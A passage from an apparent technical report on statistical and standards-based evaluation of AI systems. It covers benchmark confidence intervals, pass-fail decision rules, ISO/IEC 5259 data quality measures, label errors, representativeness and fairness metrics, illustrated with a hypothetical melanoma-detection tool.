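log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability of the language model − difficulty of the question,

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A language model with an ability of 1.6 would answer a question of average difficulty (0) correctly 83 per cent of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 only 40 per cent of the time. The method is "linear" because it adds and subtracts these effects, and "generalised" because it converts the result into a probability. It is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each language model but treats the questions as random draws from a larger supply.

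The team tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. All of them gave similar accuracies, but their intervals differed:

| Target | Method | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple average, treating questions as a random sample | Much too wide |
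| Benchmark accuracy | Average that uses several runs of each question | Narrower, and valid |
| Generalised accuracy | Simple average | Valid, but the widest of the three |
| Generalised accuracy | Average that uses several runs of each question | Narrower |
| Generalised accuracy | GLMM | Narrowest |

Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A supplier could truthfully claim that its model beat a rival's on the benchmark questions without having shown that it would do so on similar questions.

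The GLMM analysis also showed that chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the language models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of language models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the same question varied less between runs for the table problems, while the logic questions differed less from one another in difficulty.

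The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Using a GLMM usually means assuming that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which would fit badly if a benchmark contained mostly trivial and nearly impossible questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. They will find it harder to check whether the questions resemble a random sample, because question writers rarely draw them from a defined population. For a pass-or-fail test, a standard should specify the statistical model and its assumptions in advance. Otherwise, a developer could try several models and report the one with the most favorable interval.

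An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that connects a language model to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks, using a reliability scale on which 1 means that a ranking would hold under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems, each a language model with its scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying language models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the language model rankings by no more than 0.10, because most of the benchmarks in that calculation included only two scaffolds. A clinic buying a finished assistant can therefore rely on a ranking of complete systems, but a developer choosing a language model to build on needs tests with more scaffolds.

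### Many properties and many attempts

Suppose a developer tests a tool on ten properties, the tool falls just short on all of them, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. This matters when the developer can advertise whichever property passed. When a standard requires the tool to pass all ten tests, one false pass isn't enough, but a good tool can fail too. A tool with an 80 per cent chance of passing each test would pass all ten only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

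For separate claims, the simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the tests. At 0.5 per cent each, the melanoma test would need 366 melanomas instead of 184. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of positive findings that are false. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies it to its main comparisons and labels the rest as exploratory. The method suits research, but a low average rate of false findings is little help to a buyer whose system passed by mistake.

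Resubmitting a tool also raises its chance of passing by luck. A tool with a true sensitivity of 0.90 that has a 5 per cent chance of passing on one attempt has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and a better than even chance in 14. If every attempt uses the same photographs, the developer can also adjust the tool to suit them. A standard should require fresh cases for each attempt and a record of every failure. It could also divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a tool in advance, with 2.5 per cent for the first attempt and 2.5 per cent for a single retry. A developer who checks the score after every batch of patients and stops as soon as it is high enough also gets extra chances to pass by luck.

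### Deciding when the interval straddles the limit

Laboratories that measure mercury in waste water have long had to decide what to do when a result is too close to the limit to be conclusive. Their guide is JCGM 106, from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It requires a documented decision rule and distinguishes the consumer's risk, that a nonconforming product passes, from the producer's risk, that a conforming product fails.

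Under simple acceptance, or shared risk, the product passes if the measured value meets the limit, whatever the uncertainty. Guarded acceptance sets a stricter pass mark, so a pass is strong evidence that the product conforms. Guarded rejection sets a more lenient one, so a failure is strong evidence of a fault. OIML illustrates guarded rejection with a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar gun whose uncertainty is 2 per cent. A police officer who wants to be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only if the reading is 107 km/h or above.

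The table applies the three rules to a test with 200 melanomas, using one-sided 95 per cent Wilson limits for the guarded rules.

| Rule | Flags needed to pass | Chance that a tool with sensitivity 0.88 passes | Chance that a tool with sensitivity 0.92 fails | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 180 | 23% | 12% | Shared by patients and developer |
| Guarded acceptance | 187 | Under 1% | 74% | Developer |
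| Guarded rejection | 174 | 71% | Under 1% | Patients |

The tool, which flags 180 of the 200 test cases, passes under two of the rules and fails under the third. The choice of formula can also decide a close case, since the exact binomial method would require 188 flags for guarded acceptance instead of 187.

OIML also shows how to calculate the probability that a product conforms. For a lower limit, the probability is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of (measured value − limit) / standard uncertainty. If a tool flags 92 of 100 melanomas and the limit is 90 per cent, this value is (0.92 − 0.90) / 0.027 = 0.74, which gives a probability of about 77 per cent. The calculation assumes that the evaluator knew almost nothing about the tool beforehand. A hospital might accept the remaining 23 per cent chance that the product falls short of the limit for software that sorts its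 post, but is unlikely to accept it for a cancer test.

OIML leaves the choice of limits to business or policy, because it depends on the consequences of each error. For the melanoma tool, guarded acceptance is the better rule, since the developer, unlike patients, can collect more evidence. The drawback is that a limit of 0.90 in practice requires about 0.95. A committee that considers this too strict should lower the limit openly rather than leave the rule vague. It can also allow a third outcome, "not shown", which sends the developer back for more patients under a plan fixed in advance.

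The report should give enough detail for a reader to apply a different rule. For the small test, it might read: "Version 2.1 flagged 92 of 100 melanomas (sensitivity 0.92, 95 per cent Wilson interval 0.85 to 0.96). The test used one lesion per patient, from 25 practices, and the interval is not adjusted for clustering by practice. This was the first attempt. The result does not show that sensitivity is at least 0.90."

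## What can be measured in a training dataset?

The developer of the melanoma tool trained it on a separate set of photographs before testing it. Some of those photographs may lack information, appear twice or be labelled with the wrong diagnosis, and a standard can specify how to count such faults. The main international standard on this subject is the ISO/IEC 5259 series, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024).

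### The parts of the series

Part 1 contains an overview, vocabulary and examples. Part 2 describes a data quality model, meaning a chosen list of characteristics such as accuracy and completeness. It also gives formulas for measuring these characteristics and guidance on reporting the results. In May 2025 CEN and CENELEC approved ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an unmodified European edition of Part 2.

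Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. ISO/IEC states in the scope that the document "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", although it includes a reference process that organisations can adapt. Like ISO/IEC 42001, Part 3 therefore sets no numerical limits on, for example, wrong labels.

Part 4 is a process framework for training and evaluation data. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the European draft of Part 4, includes guidance on organising the labelling of data for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the answers attached. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and learning from unlabelled or partly labelled data. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and standards, lists two further parts, one on data governance and one on visualising data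 quality.

### The characteristics in Part 2

| Group | Characteristics | Example for the melanoma photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (properties of the data itself) | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness | Does each label match the patient's real diagnosis? |
| Inherent and system-dependent | Accessibility, compliance, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability | Can the developer trace a photograph to the clinic that took it? |
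| System-dependent | Availability, portability, recoverability | Can the developer restore the photographs after a disk fails? |
| Additional | Auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity, timeliness | Are there enough melanomas to learn from? |

The first three groups come from ISO/IEC 25012, a 2008 standard for data in general. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the standard's 15 characteristics were not written with training data in mind. Part 2 keeps all of them except confidentiality and adds the nine in the last row.

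Currentness and timeliness are easy to confuse. Currentness is about whether data is the right age, while timeliness is about how soon it became available after the event it records. A photograph from 2010 that reached the database the next day is timely, but it may be too old to resemble the images today's dermatoscopes produce. Diversity is a vaguer term. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that researchers use several definitions and often don't make clear which one they mean.

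### From a characteristic to a number

Most measures in Part 2 are ratios, *X* = *A*/*B*, where *A* is the number of items that meet a requirement and *B* is the number to which it applies. ISO/IEC calls *A* and *B* quality measure elements and the calculation that combines them a measurement function. The table follows the account of the formulas in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026).

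| Measure | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Value completeness | Cells that contain a value | All cells |
| Record completeness | Records with no missing value | All records |
| Syntactic accuracy | Items whose values have a valid form | Items that need a valid form |
| Semantic accuracy | Values that match the truth | Values checked |
| Accuracy range | Values inside a required interval | Values checked |
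| Risk of inaccuracy | Outliers | Values checked |

For the last measure, a lower score is better. Some measures are not ratios of this kind, such as one that compares the distribution of values in a column with a reference distribution.

The formulas leave many details unspecified. For example, ISO/IEC specifies that syntactic accuracy counts values with a valid form, but not how to decide which forms are valid. Jung and colleagues argue that this "simply moves the problem to another level", and that organisations hardly use the measures as a result. They sort the measures by what a tester needs besides the data. A tester can calculate value completeness from the data alone. The accuracy range also requires a parameter, such as the highest plausible age, which an expert can set or a program can learn from clean data. Some measures, including the one for representativeness, need human judgement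 and can't be automated.

### Measuring 10,000 photographs

Suppose the training set, like the test set, has 10,000 photographs, with 200 labelled as melanomas and 9,800 as harmless. Each record has five fields: age, body site, skin type, camera and diagnosis. The age is missing from 600 records and the skin type from 900 others.

- Value completeness is 48,500 / 50,000, or 97 per cent.
- Record completeness is 8,500 / 10,000, or 85 per cent.

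If the 600 records without an age were among the 900 without a skin type, record completeness would rise to 91 per cent, although the same number of values would be missing. A requirement for "95 per cent completeness" therefore has to specify which measure of completeness it uses. Neither score shows whether the missing skin types all come from one clinic, which could matter more than how many are missing.

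A program also has to recognise missing values. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a Technical Report from a European telecommunications standards body, tests 18 measures on real datasets. One of the datasets, from the 1994 US census, marks missing answers with a question mark. ETSI counted 4,262 of these among 455,854 cells, so the dataset was 99.1 per cent complete, but a program that looked only for empty cells would have reported 100 per cent.

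Counting duplicates requires a rule for what makes two records the same. If the 10,000 melanoma files contain 9,700 different photographs of 9,100 lesions on 8,600 patients, the duplicate rate is 3, 9 or 14 per cent, depending on whether the rule matches photographs, lesions or patients. In an example with five customer records, ETSI matches on national identity number and finds 40 per cent duplicates, but matching on customer number would find none. Exact copies add nothing new to the training data. A second photograph of the same lesion from another angle may be useful, as long as both stay out of the test data.

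For class balance, *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) uses a score of 1 for classes of equal size, falling towards 0 as they become less equal. With two classes, its formula reduces to the smaller class divided by the larger:

balance = 200 / 9,800 = 0.02.

The developer could raise this score of 0.02 to a perfect 1 by deleting 9,600 photographs of harmless lesions, but that would probably make the tool worse. The low score reflects general practice, where 2 per cent of patients' lesions are melanomas. A dataset can't have equal classes and also match general practice, so the developer has to decide which matters more for training. Part 2 also has balance measures for the brightness and resolution of images. Comparing these between the two classes could reveal a channel effect, such as most of the melanoma photographs having been taken with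 better cameras.

### How many labels are wrong?

Suppose one skin specialist labelled all 10,000 photographs. The developer draws 400 at random and asks a second specialist to label them without seeing the first specialist's labels.

| | Second specialist: melanoma | Second specialist: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First specialist: melanoma** | 5 | 3 |
| **First specialist: harmless** | 9 | 383 |

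If the second specialist is always right, 12 of the 400 labels are wrong, or 3 per cent. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, or about 170 to 520 wrong labels in the whole dataset. If a contract allowed at most 4 per cent and used guarded acceptance, the sample could contain no more than nine errors, so this dataset would fail.

Label accuracy is 97 per cent overall but much lower for melanomas. The second specialist rejected three of the eight melanoma labels and nine of the 392 harmless ones. At those rates, 75 of the 200 melanoma labels in the full dataset would be wrong, and 225 melanomas would be labelled harmless. Only 125 of the 350 real melanomas would be labelled correctly.

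Eight photographs are too few for a reliable estimate of the share of melanoma labels that are wrong, as the interval runs from 14 to 69 per cent. A better plan is to relabel all 200 photographs in the melanoma class and a random sample of the 9,800 labelled harmless, and to report an error rate for each class. The harmless sample should be large, because even a small error rate among 9,800 photographs can mean many mislabelled melanomas.

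The choice of which labels to check can also make a dataset look better than it is. The labels in the census data show whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. To assess them, ETSI checked the labels of the 153 people with capital gains above that amount. All 153 were right, and ETSI reported label consistency of 100 per cent. But these people were less than half a per cent of the 32,561 in the dataset, and their labels were among the easiest to get right.

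### Agreement between annotators

The second specialist can be wrong too, so the table really shows how often two people agree. Cohen's kappa gives a less flattering result than 97 per cent. The first specialist called 2 per cent of the sample melanoma and the second 3.5 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.02 × 0.035 + 0.98 × 0.965 = 0.946.

Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946), or about 0.44. The two specialists who rated the tool's explanations had a higher kappa, 0.50, although they agreed only 84 per cent of the time. Raw agreement on the photographs is higher because almost all of them show harmless lesions, and it is easy to agree that an ordinary mole is harmless.

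Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. In a sample where each specialist called half the photographs melanoma, the same 97 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. A requirement for a minimum kappa should specify how to draw the sample, or a developer could pass by adding photographs of melanomas.

### When disagreement is information

Developers often settle disagreements over labels by majority vote. Suppose five specialists look at each photograph, and for 100 photographs three say melanoma and two say harmless. Biopsies later show that 60 of the 100 were melanomas. A majority vote labels all 100 as melanoma, so 40 labels are wrong, and they look the same as labels on which all five specialists agreed. If the developer keeps the votes, the tool can learn to give such lesions a score near 0.6, which would be more informative to a doctor than a confident verdict.

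People with different backgrounds may disagree about whether a joke is offensive without anyone making a mistake, and no laboratory test can settle the question the way a biopsy usually can for melanoma. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* includes annotators' backgrounds among the things researchers mean by diversity. Majority voting removes some of that diversity by dropping the minority's answers from the data.

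Some disagreement between annotators is error caused by haste or vague instructions. Developers can check for this by showing annotators some items again a few weeks later. If annotators often contradict their earlier labels, the developer should look at the instructions first. If each annotator is consistent but they differ from one another, the disagreement is more likely to reflect a real difference in judgment. A standard should require developers to keep every annotator's label, because nobody can recover the individual labels from the majority vote.

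### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Label errors are common even in datasets that thousands of researchers have used. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and paid workers checked them and found that about half were errors. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These figures are minimums because workers didn't check the labels that the algorithm had passed.

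The errors could also change which model looked best. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. Larger models tended to be better at reproducing the wrong labels.

Tests for language models have similar problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5 per cent contained an error. They found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions they analysed, so an overall error rate can hide a subject or task type where the reference answers are close to useless. Agent benchmarks are no more reliable, with errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

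### Does a good score predict a good model?

A quality score can miss serious faults that its measure does not check for. Jung and colleagues took 1,000 hospital records, used four-fifths of them to teach their program what normal values look like, and introduced errors into the rest. Syntactic accuracy fell by 0.49 when they put typing errors in half the values of each affected column, but it barely changed when they replaced half the values with others from the same column, because every replacement was valid. Similarly, the measure would catch the misspelled label "melanona" but not a melanoma labelled as harmless.

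Other measures failed in different ways. Dividing numbers by 100, to simulate a unit error, left the accuracy range unchanged because the new values were still inside the permitted interval. One measure from ISO/IEC 25024, an older standard that Part 2 builds on, improved as the data got worse. It gives repeated values a lower score, which makes sense for patient numbers, but typing errors in other columns created new values and raised the score.

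Semantic accuracy is closer to what most people mean by accuracy. Jung and colleagues used a language model to judge each value in the context of its record, and the score fell for every kind of wrong value they tried. But when they swapped half the values, it fell by 0.57. Rejecting only the swapped values would have lowered it by about 0.50 at most, so the language model must also have rejected some correct ones.

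Their second experiment compared quality scores with a model's performance. They trained a model on 745,380 synthetic patient records to predict which patients would fall, then damaged the test records in five ways, including removing nursing assessments, miscoding risk levels and changing ages by 100 years. They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who fell than to one who didn't. A model that guesses at random would get 0.5.

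| Damaged cells | ROC-AUC | Accuracy range | Value completeness | Syntactic accuracy | Record completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.535 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.776 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.975 | 0 |

Several scores fell along with the model's performance, so a sudden drop in one of them is a good reason to investigate. The absolute values are much less useful. Requiring value completeness of at least 0.90 would have excluded the undamaged data, on which the model did best. Syntactic accuracy was still 0.975 when half the cells were damaged. Record completeness was always zero because every record had at least one missing value, and two other measures gave no score.

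This model learned from clean records, so the results show what happens when a finished model receives bad data. Training on bad data can have very different effects. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 per cent of the labels were right, including those right by chance, but the networks still identified more than 90 per cent of test images correctly. The errors were spread over all the wrong digits, so the right label remained slightly more common than any other.

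Systematic errors don't cancel out like this. Suppose the first specialist labelled all ten melanomas on the soles of patients' feet as harmless. Only 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 labels would be wrong, but the tool might learn to ignore melanomas there. A dataset with 99.9 per cent label accuracy could therefore produce a more dangerous tool than one with many random errors.

Experiments with artificial defects can underestimate this danger. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data*, which covers 15 algorithms and six aspects of data quality, describes removing values and changing labels completely at random, but real faults tend to cluster in particular clinics, devices or groups of patients. Jung and colleagues included some clustered faults, but acknowledge that artificial errors may not resemble real ones.

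Cleaner data isn't always better either. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* warns that a model trained on data with little noise may do badly in clinics where the data is noisier, and that adding noise can sometimes help. If the melanoma developer removed every slightly blurred photograph, the quality scores might rise while the tool became less accurate on the photographs that busy doctors take.

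### What the series leaves to the user

An organisation that uses Part 2 chooses its own characteristics and measures. According to ISO/IEC, its acceptance criteria depend on how it will use the data and "can be quantitative or qualitative". This freedom is reasonable because the requirements for a sales prediction dataset differ from those for a cancer detection dataset, but it also allows a supplier to leave out the characteristics on which its data is weak. A buyer who cares about label accuracy should ask for it specifically, along with the method of checking.

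*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on collecting data from vehicles, argues that the quality of a dataset cannot itself be measured, and that evaluators have to assess separate characteristics. People still often want a single score. ETSI's measure of integrity, for example, is the plain average of completeness, accuracy and consistency, so a dataset with perfect completeness and consistency would score 90 per cent even if its accuracy were only 70 per cent. ETSI recommends different weights for different fields, such as more weight on accuracy for industrial sensors and on bias and anonymity for data about people, but it doesn't specify their values. For the melanoma photographs, a separate minimum for each characteristic would be safer than any weighted average, because complete records can't make up for wrong diagnoses.

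Target values are harder to choose, because the right limit depends on how much a fault harms the finished tool. The developer can estimate this by deliberately adding errors. For example, it could change 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the melanoma labels to "harmless" in copies of the training data, retrain the tool on each copy and measure its sensitivity on validation data with carefully checked labels. If sensitivity stays above 0.90 with 2 per cent of labels changed but falls below it with 5 per cent, there is some evidence for a limit of 2 per cent. The developer should concentrate the errors on lesions that specialists find difficult, since random errors would probably make the limit too high.

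## When is a dataset representative enough, and how is bias assessed?

Even if every label in the melanoma training set were right, the tool could still work poorly for patients who rarely appear in it. Standards and laws require "representative" data to prevent this, but a dataset can only be representative of a particular population. Photographs from 10,000 consecutive patients in general practice may represent general practice well but would represent the specialist clinic badly, because melanomas are ten times as common there.

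ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the final draft of Technical Specification TS 12791, defines representativeness as a "qualitative assessment" of how closely a dataset's properties approximate the statistical properties of the target population. A note adds that measures of size, distribution or composition can quantify it. The final draft of Part 2 of the 5259 series, ISO/IEC's *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made".

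An evaluator therefore needs facts about the population before assessing the data. According to *Data Quality Assessment* (2024), summary figures such as the share of patients in each age group are often enough. A requirement for the melanoma tool could specify "adults in Spain whose general practitioner photographs a skin lesion" and cite the source of the population figures. It should also include a date, because populations change.

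Calling a dataset "representative" is little more than praise unless the population it represents is named. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller found this use when they reviewed the word's meanings in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, found it again in AI research. For example, the documentation for a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia describes the sample as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", without giving a reason.

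### Three meanings of "representative"

A requirement that names the population can still mean at least three things.

| Meaning | What the dataset needs | Example for the melanoma tool |
|---|---|---|
| Matching proportions | Each group has the same share of the data as of the population | 15% of photographs show the darkest skin types because 15% of patients have them |
| Coverage | Every relevant condition appears, however rare it is | There are photographs of every skin type on every part of the body |
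| Enough cases of each group | Each group is large enough to measure performance separately | Each skin-type group has 184 melanomas |

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare a dataset that matches the population's proportions to a model train set, and one that covers every group to Noah's Ark, which took a pair of each species whatever its numbers. In the dataset papers they surveyed, researchers use both ideas, often without making clear which one they mean.

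Medical data specialists use "representativeness" even more broadly. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* includes variety, dataset size, level of detail, coverage and class balance under the term, although balancing classes can conflict with matching the population's proportions. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for the same framework, has one measure of dataset size, the total number of records, which doesn't show whether any particular group is large enough.

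### When the meanings conflict

Suppose the developer tracks down the missing skin types and finds that the darkest types make up 4 per cent of the training photographs, or 400 of 10,000, but 15 per cent of patients in general practice. The data could still cover the group if those 400 photographs show enough for the tool to learn from. If only two of them are melanomas, the tool has almost no examples of melanoma on dark skin. ISO/IEC TS 12791 suggests comparing the ratio of positive to negative examples within each group, which would reveal this problem.

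A test set with matching proportions can still contain too few cases to measure performance for each group. The test described earlier needs 184 melanomas. If melanoma were equally common in all skin types, about 28 of them (15 per cent) would come from the darkest group. Even if the tool flagged all 28, this would not show with 95 per cent confidence that its sensitivity in that group is above 0.90, which would take at least 29 melanomas without a miss. If melanoma were only a fifth as common in the darkest group as in the others, the test set would contain about six melanomas from that group.

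Recruiting more consecutive patients would be expensive. If melanoma is a fifth as common in the darkest group as in the others, and 2 per cent of all lesions are still melanomas, the developer would need about 270,000 photographs to find 184 melanomas in that group. Recruiting only patients with the darkest skin types would reduce this to about 40,000. The developer could also collect confirmed melanomas from specialist clinics, but these might be easier to recognise.

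A deliberately enlarged group distorts the overall score unless the evaluator corrects for it. Suppose the tool flags 95 per cent of melanomas on other skin types and 80 per cent on the darkest. In a test with equal numbers of melanomas from the two groups, its sensitivity is 0.875, below the limit of 0.90. Weighting each group by its share of melanomas in the population gives

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.93,

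so the tool passes. If only six of 184 melanomas come from the darkest group, the figure rises to about 0.945. The rarer the disease is in a group, the less the group's poor results affect the total. The requirement should therefore set a minimum for each group as well as for the whole population.

Survey researchers have long oversampled small groups and weighted the results. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts based on a US survey that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the results to match the population. The European Union's AI Act also leaves room for this approach. Article 10(3) requires data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", but *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) shows that providers may meet the requirement with a combination of datasets. The developer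 could use one proportional test set for the overall result and a second, larger sample for the darkest skin types.

No dataset can contain enough cases of every combination of attributes. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project to balance the demographics of ImageNet, which could adjust only one attribute at a time because there were too few images for combinations such as race and gender. Somebody has to choose which groups and combinations matter most, though a standard can require developers to name them.

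### One distance, and what it misses

One simple way to compare a dataset's distribution with the population's is the total variation distance,

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population and *q*ᵢ is its share of the dataset. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no group in common. It is also the smallest share of the data that the developer would have to replace to match the population.

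| Skin types | Patients | Training photographs | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 45% | 61% | 61% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| Darkest | 15% | 4% | 15% |
| Distance from patients | | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two datasets are equally far from the population, but only the training photographs have too few of the darkest skin types. The distance also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a set of 20 photographs with nine, eight and three from the three groups would match the population exactly, even though three photographs are far too few to assess a group. Leaving out a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients may add only 0.01 to the distance.

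The measure also reflects only the characteristics the evaluator compares. A dataset could match the population on skin type and body site but contain no photographs of dark-skinned patients' feet. The developer could calculate the distance for combinations of characteristics, but many combinations would have few or no cases. A limit on distance can reveal a poor match between a dataset and its population, but a standard also needs a minimum number of cases for each group.

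### Bias and unfairness

*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This is broader than the everyday meaning, and it makes some bias necessary, since a classifier has to treat melanomas and moles differently. The problem is unwanted bias. ISO/IEC declines to define fairness because views of it vary between cultures, generations and political opinions.

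Equal treatment isn't necessarily fair either. ISO/IEC gives the example of a policy that rejects every applicant, which is unbiased but would seem unfair to qualified applicants. Similarly, the melanoma tool that never flags anything treats every group equally but misses every melanoma.

Evaluators can compare how a system treats different groups in several ways. Let *Y* be 1 if a lesion is a melanoma and 0 if it is harmless, let *Ŷ* be 1 if the tool flags it, and let *A* be the patient's group. The expression P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *m*) means the probability that the tool flags a lesion from group *m*. For any two groups *m* and *n*, the main measures require the following:

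- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *m*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *n*). The tool flags the same share of lesions in both groups.
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *m*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *n*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups.
- Calibration: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *m*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *n*) = *s*, where *S* is the tool's score. Among lesions with a score of 0.6, 60 per cent are melanomas in both groups.

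ISO/IEC also names the two halves of equalized odds. Equality of opportunity requires only equal sensitivity, and predictive equality requires only equal false alarm rates. TR 24027 does not list calibration among its fairness measures. For a tool that outputs yes or no instead of a score, the closest equivalent to calibration is equal precision, meaning that a flag is equally likely to be right in both groups.

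### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 2 per cent of lesions in one group and 0.4 per cent in the other are melanomas. These shares are the groups' base rates. The table shows 10,000 lesions from each group, with two possible results for the darkest skin types.

| | Other skin types | Darkest, with equal error rates | Darkest, with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 200 | 40 | 40 |
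| Melanomas flagged | 180 | 36 | 36 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 1,992 | 392 |
| Share of lesions flagged | 21.4% | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 20% | 3.9% |
| Precision | 8.4% | 1.8% | 8.4% |

With equal error rates, a flag is almost five times as likely to be right for patients with other skin types as for those with the darkest skin. To equalize precision at the same sensitivity, the tool's false alarms in the darkest group would have to be cut to about a fifth, so the error rates would no longer match.

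The conflict follows from the formula for precision. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different base rates, the tool's precision must differ between them unless it raises no false alarms or finds no melanomas. The share of lesions flagged, *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*, must also differ unless *t* equals *f*, which would mean the tool flags harmless lesions at the same rate as melanomas and so can't help tell them apart.

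*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived the conflict between precision and error rates for tools that give yes-or-no answers. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, a score cannot be calibrated within each group and also have the same average across groups for both positive cases and negative cases. Better engineering can shrink the differences, but in most real cases no tool could meet a standard that demanded exact equality on all the measures.

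The right measure depends on what the system does. For the melanoma tool, equal sensitivity matters most, because a missed cancer can be fatal. Equal selection rates would make little sense if one group has fewer melanomas. Equal selection rates are easier to defend for a hiring tool whose training data reflects past employers' prejudices. Equal error rates are useful only if *Y* is right, because a hiring tool could match those employers' decisions equally well in every group and still repeat their prejudices.

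A developer can also meet a limit on the gap between groups by making the tool worse for the better-served group. If sensitivity is 0.95 in one group and 0.80 in the other, lowering the first to 0.80 would close the gap. ISO/IEC mentions an alternative, minimax fairness, which aims to make the result for the worst-served group as good as possible. A minimum sensitivity for every group has a similar purpose and is easier to check.

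### What TR 24027 and TS 12791 leave open

TR 24027, which contains no requirements, describes how bias can enter through people's assumptions, data and engineering decisions, and how to measure it. It suggests that evaluators choose the relevant groups, justify their measures and fix the permitted difference, or "delta", before testing. A system can count as sufficiently fair if the differences are within a "sufficiently small delta", but the report gives no value for it.

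Whether a system passes also depends on whether the delta is expressed as a difference or a ratio. In the table, precision differs by 6.6 percentage points between the groups with equal error rates. The system would pass if the permitted difference were 7 points, but fail if each group's precision had to be at least half of any other group's.

A performance gap between groups is hard to measure when one group is small. Suppose the tool flags 25 of 28 melanomas on the darkest skin and 148 of 156 on other skin types. The gap is 5.6 percentage points, but a 95 per cent interval that combines the Wilson limits for the two groups runs from −3 to 22 points, so the true gap could plausibly be below 5 points or above 20.

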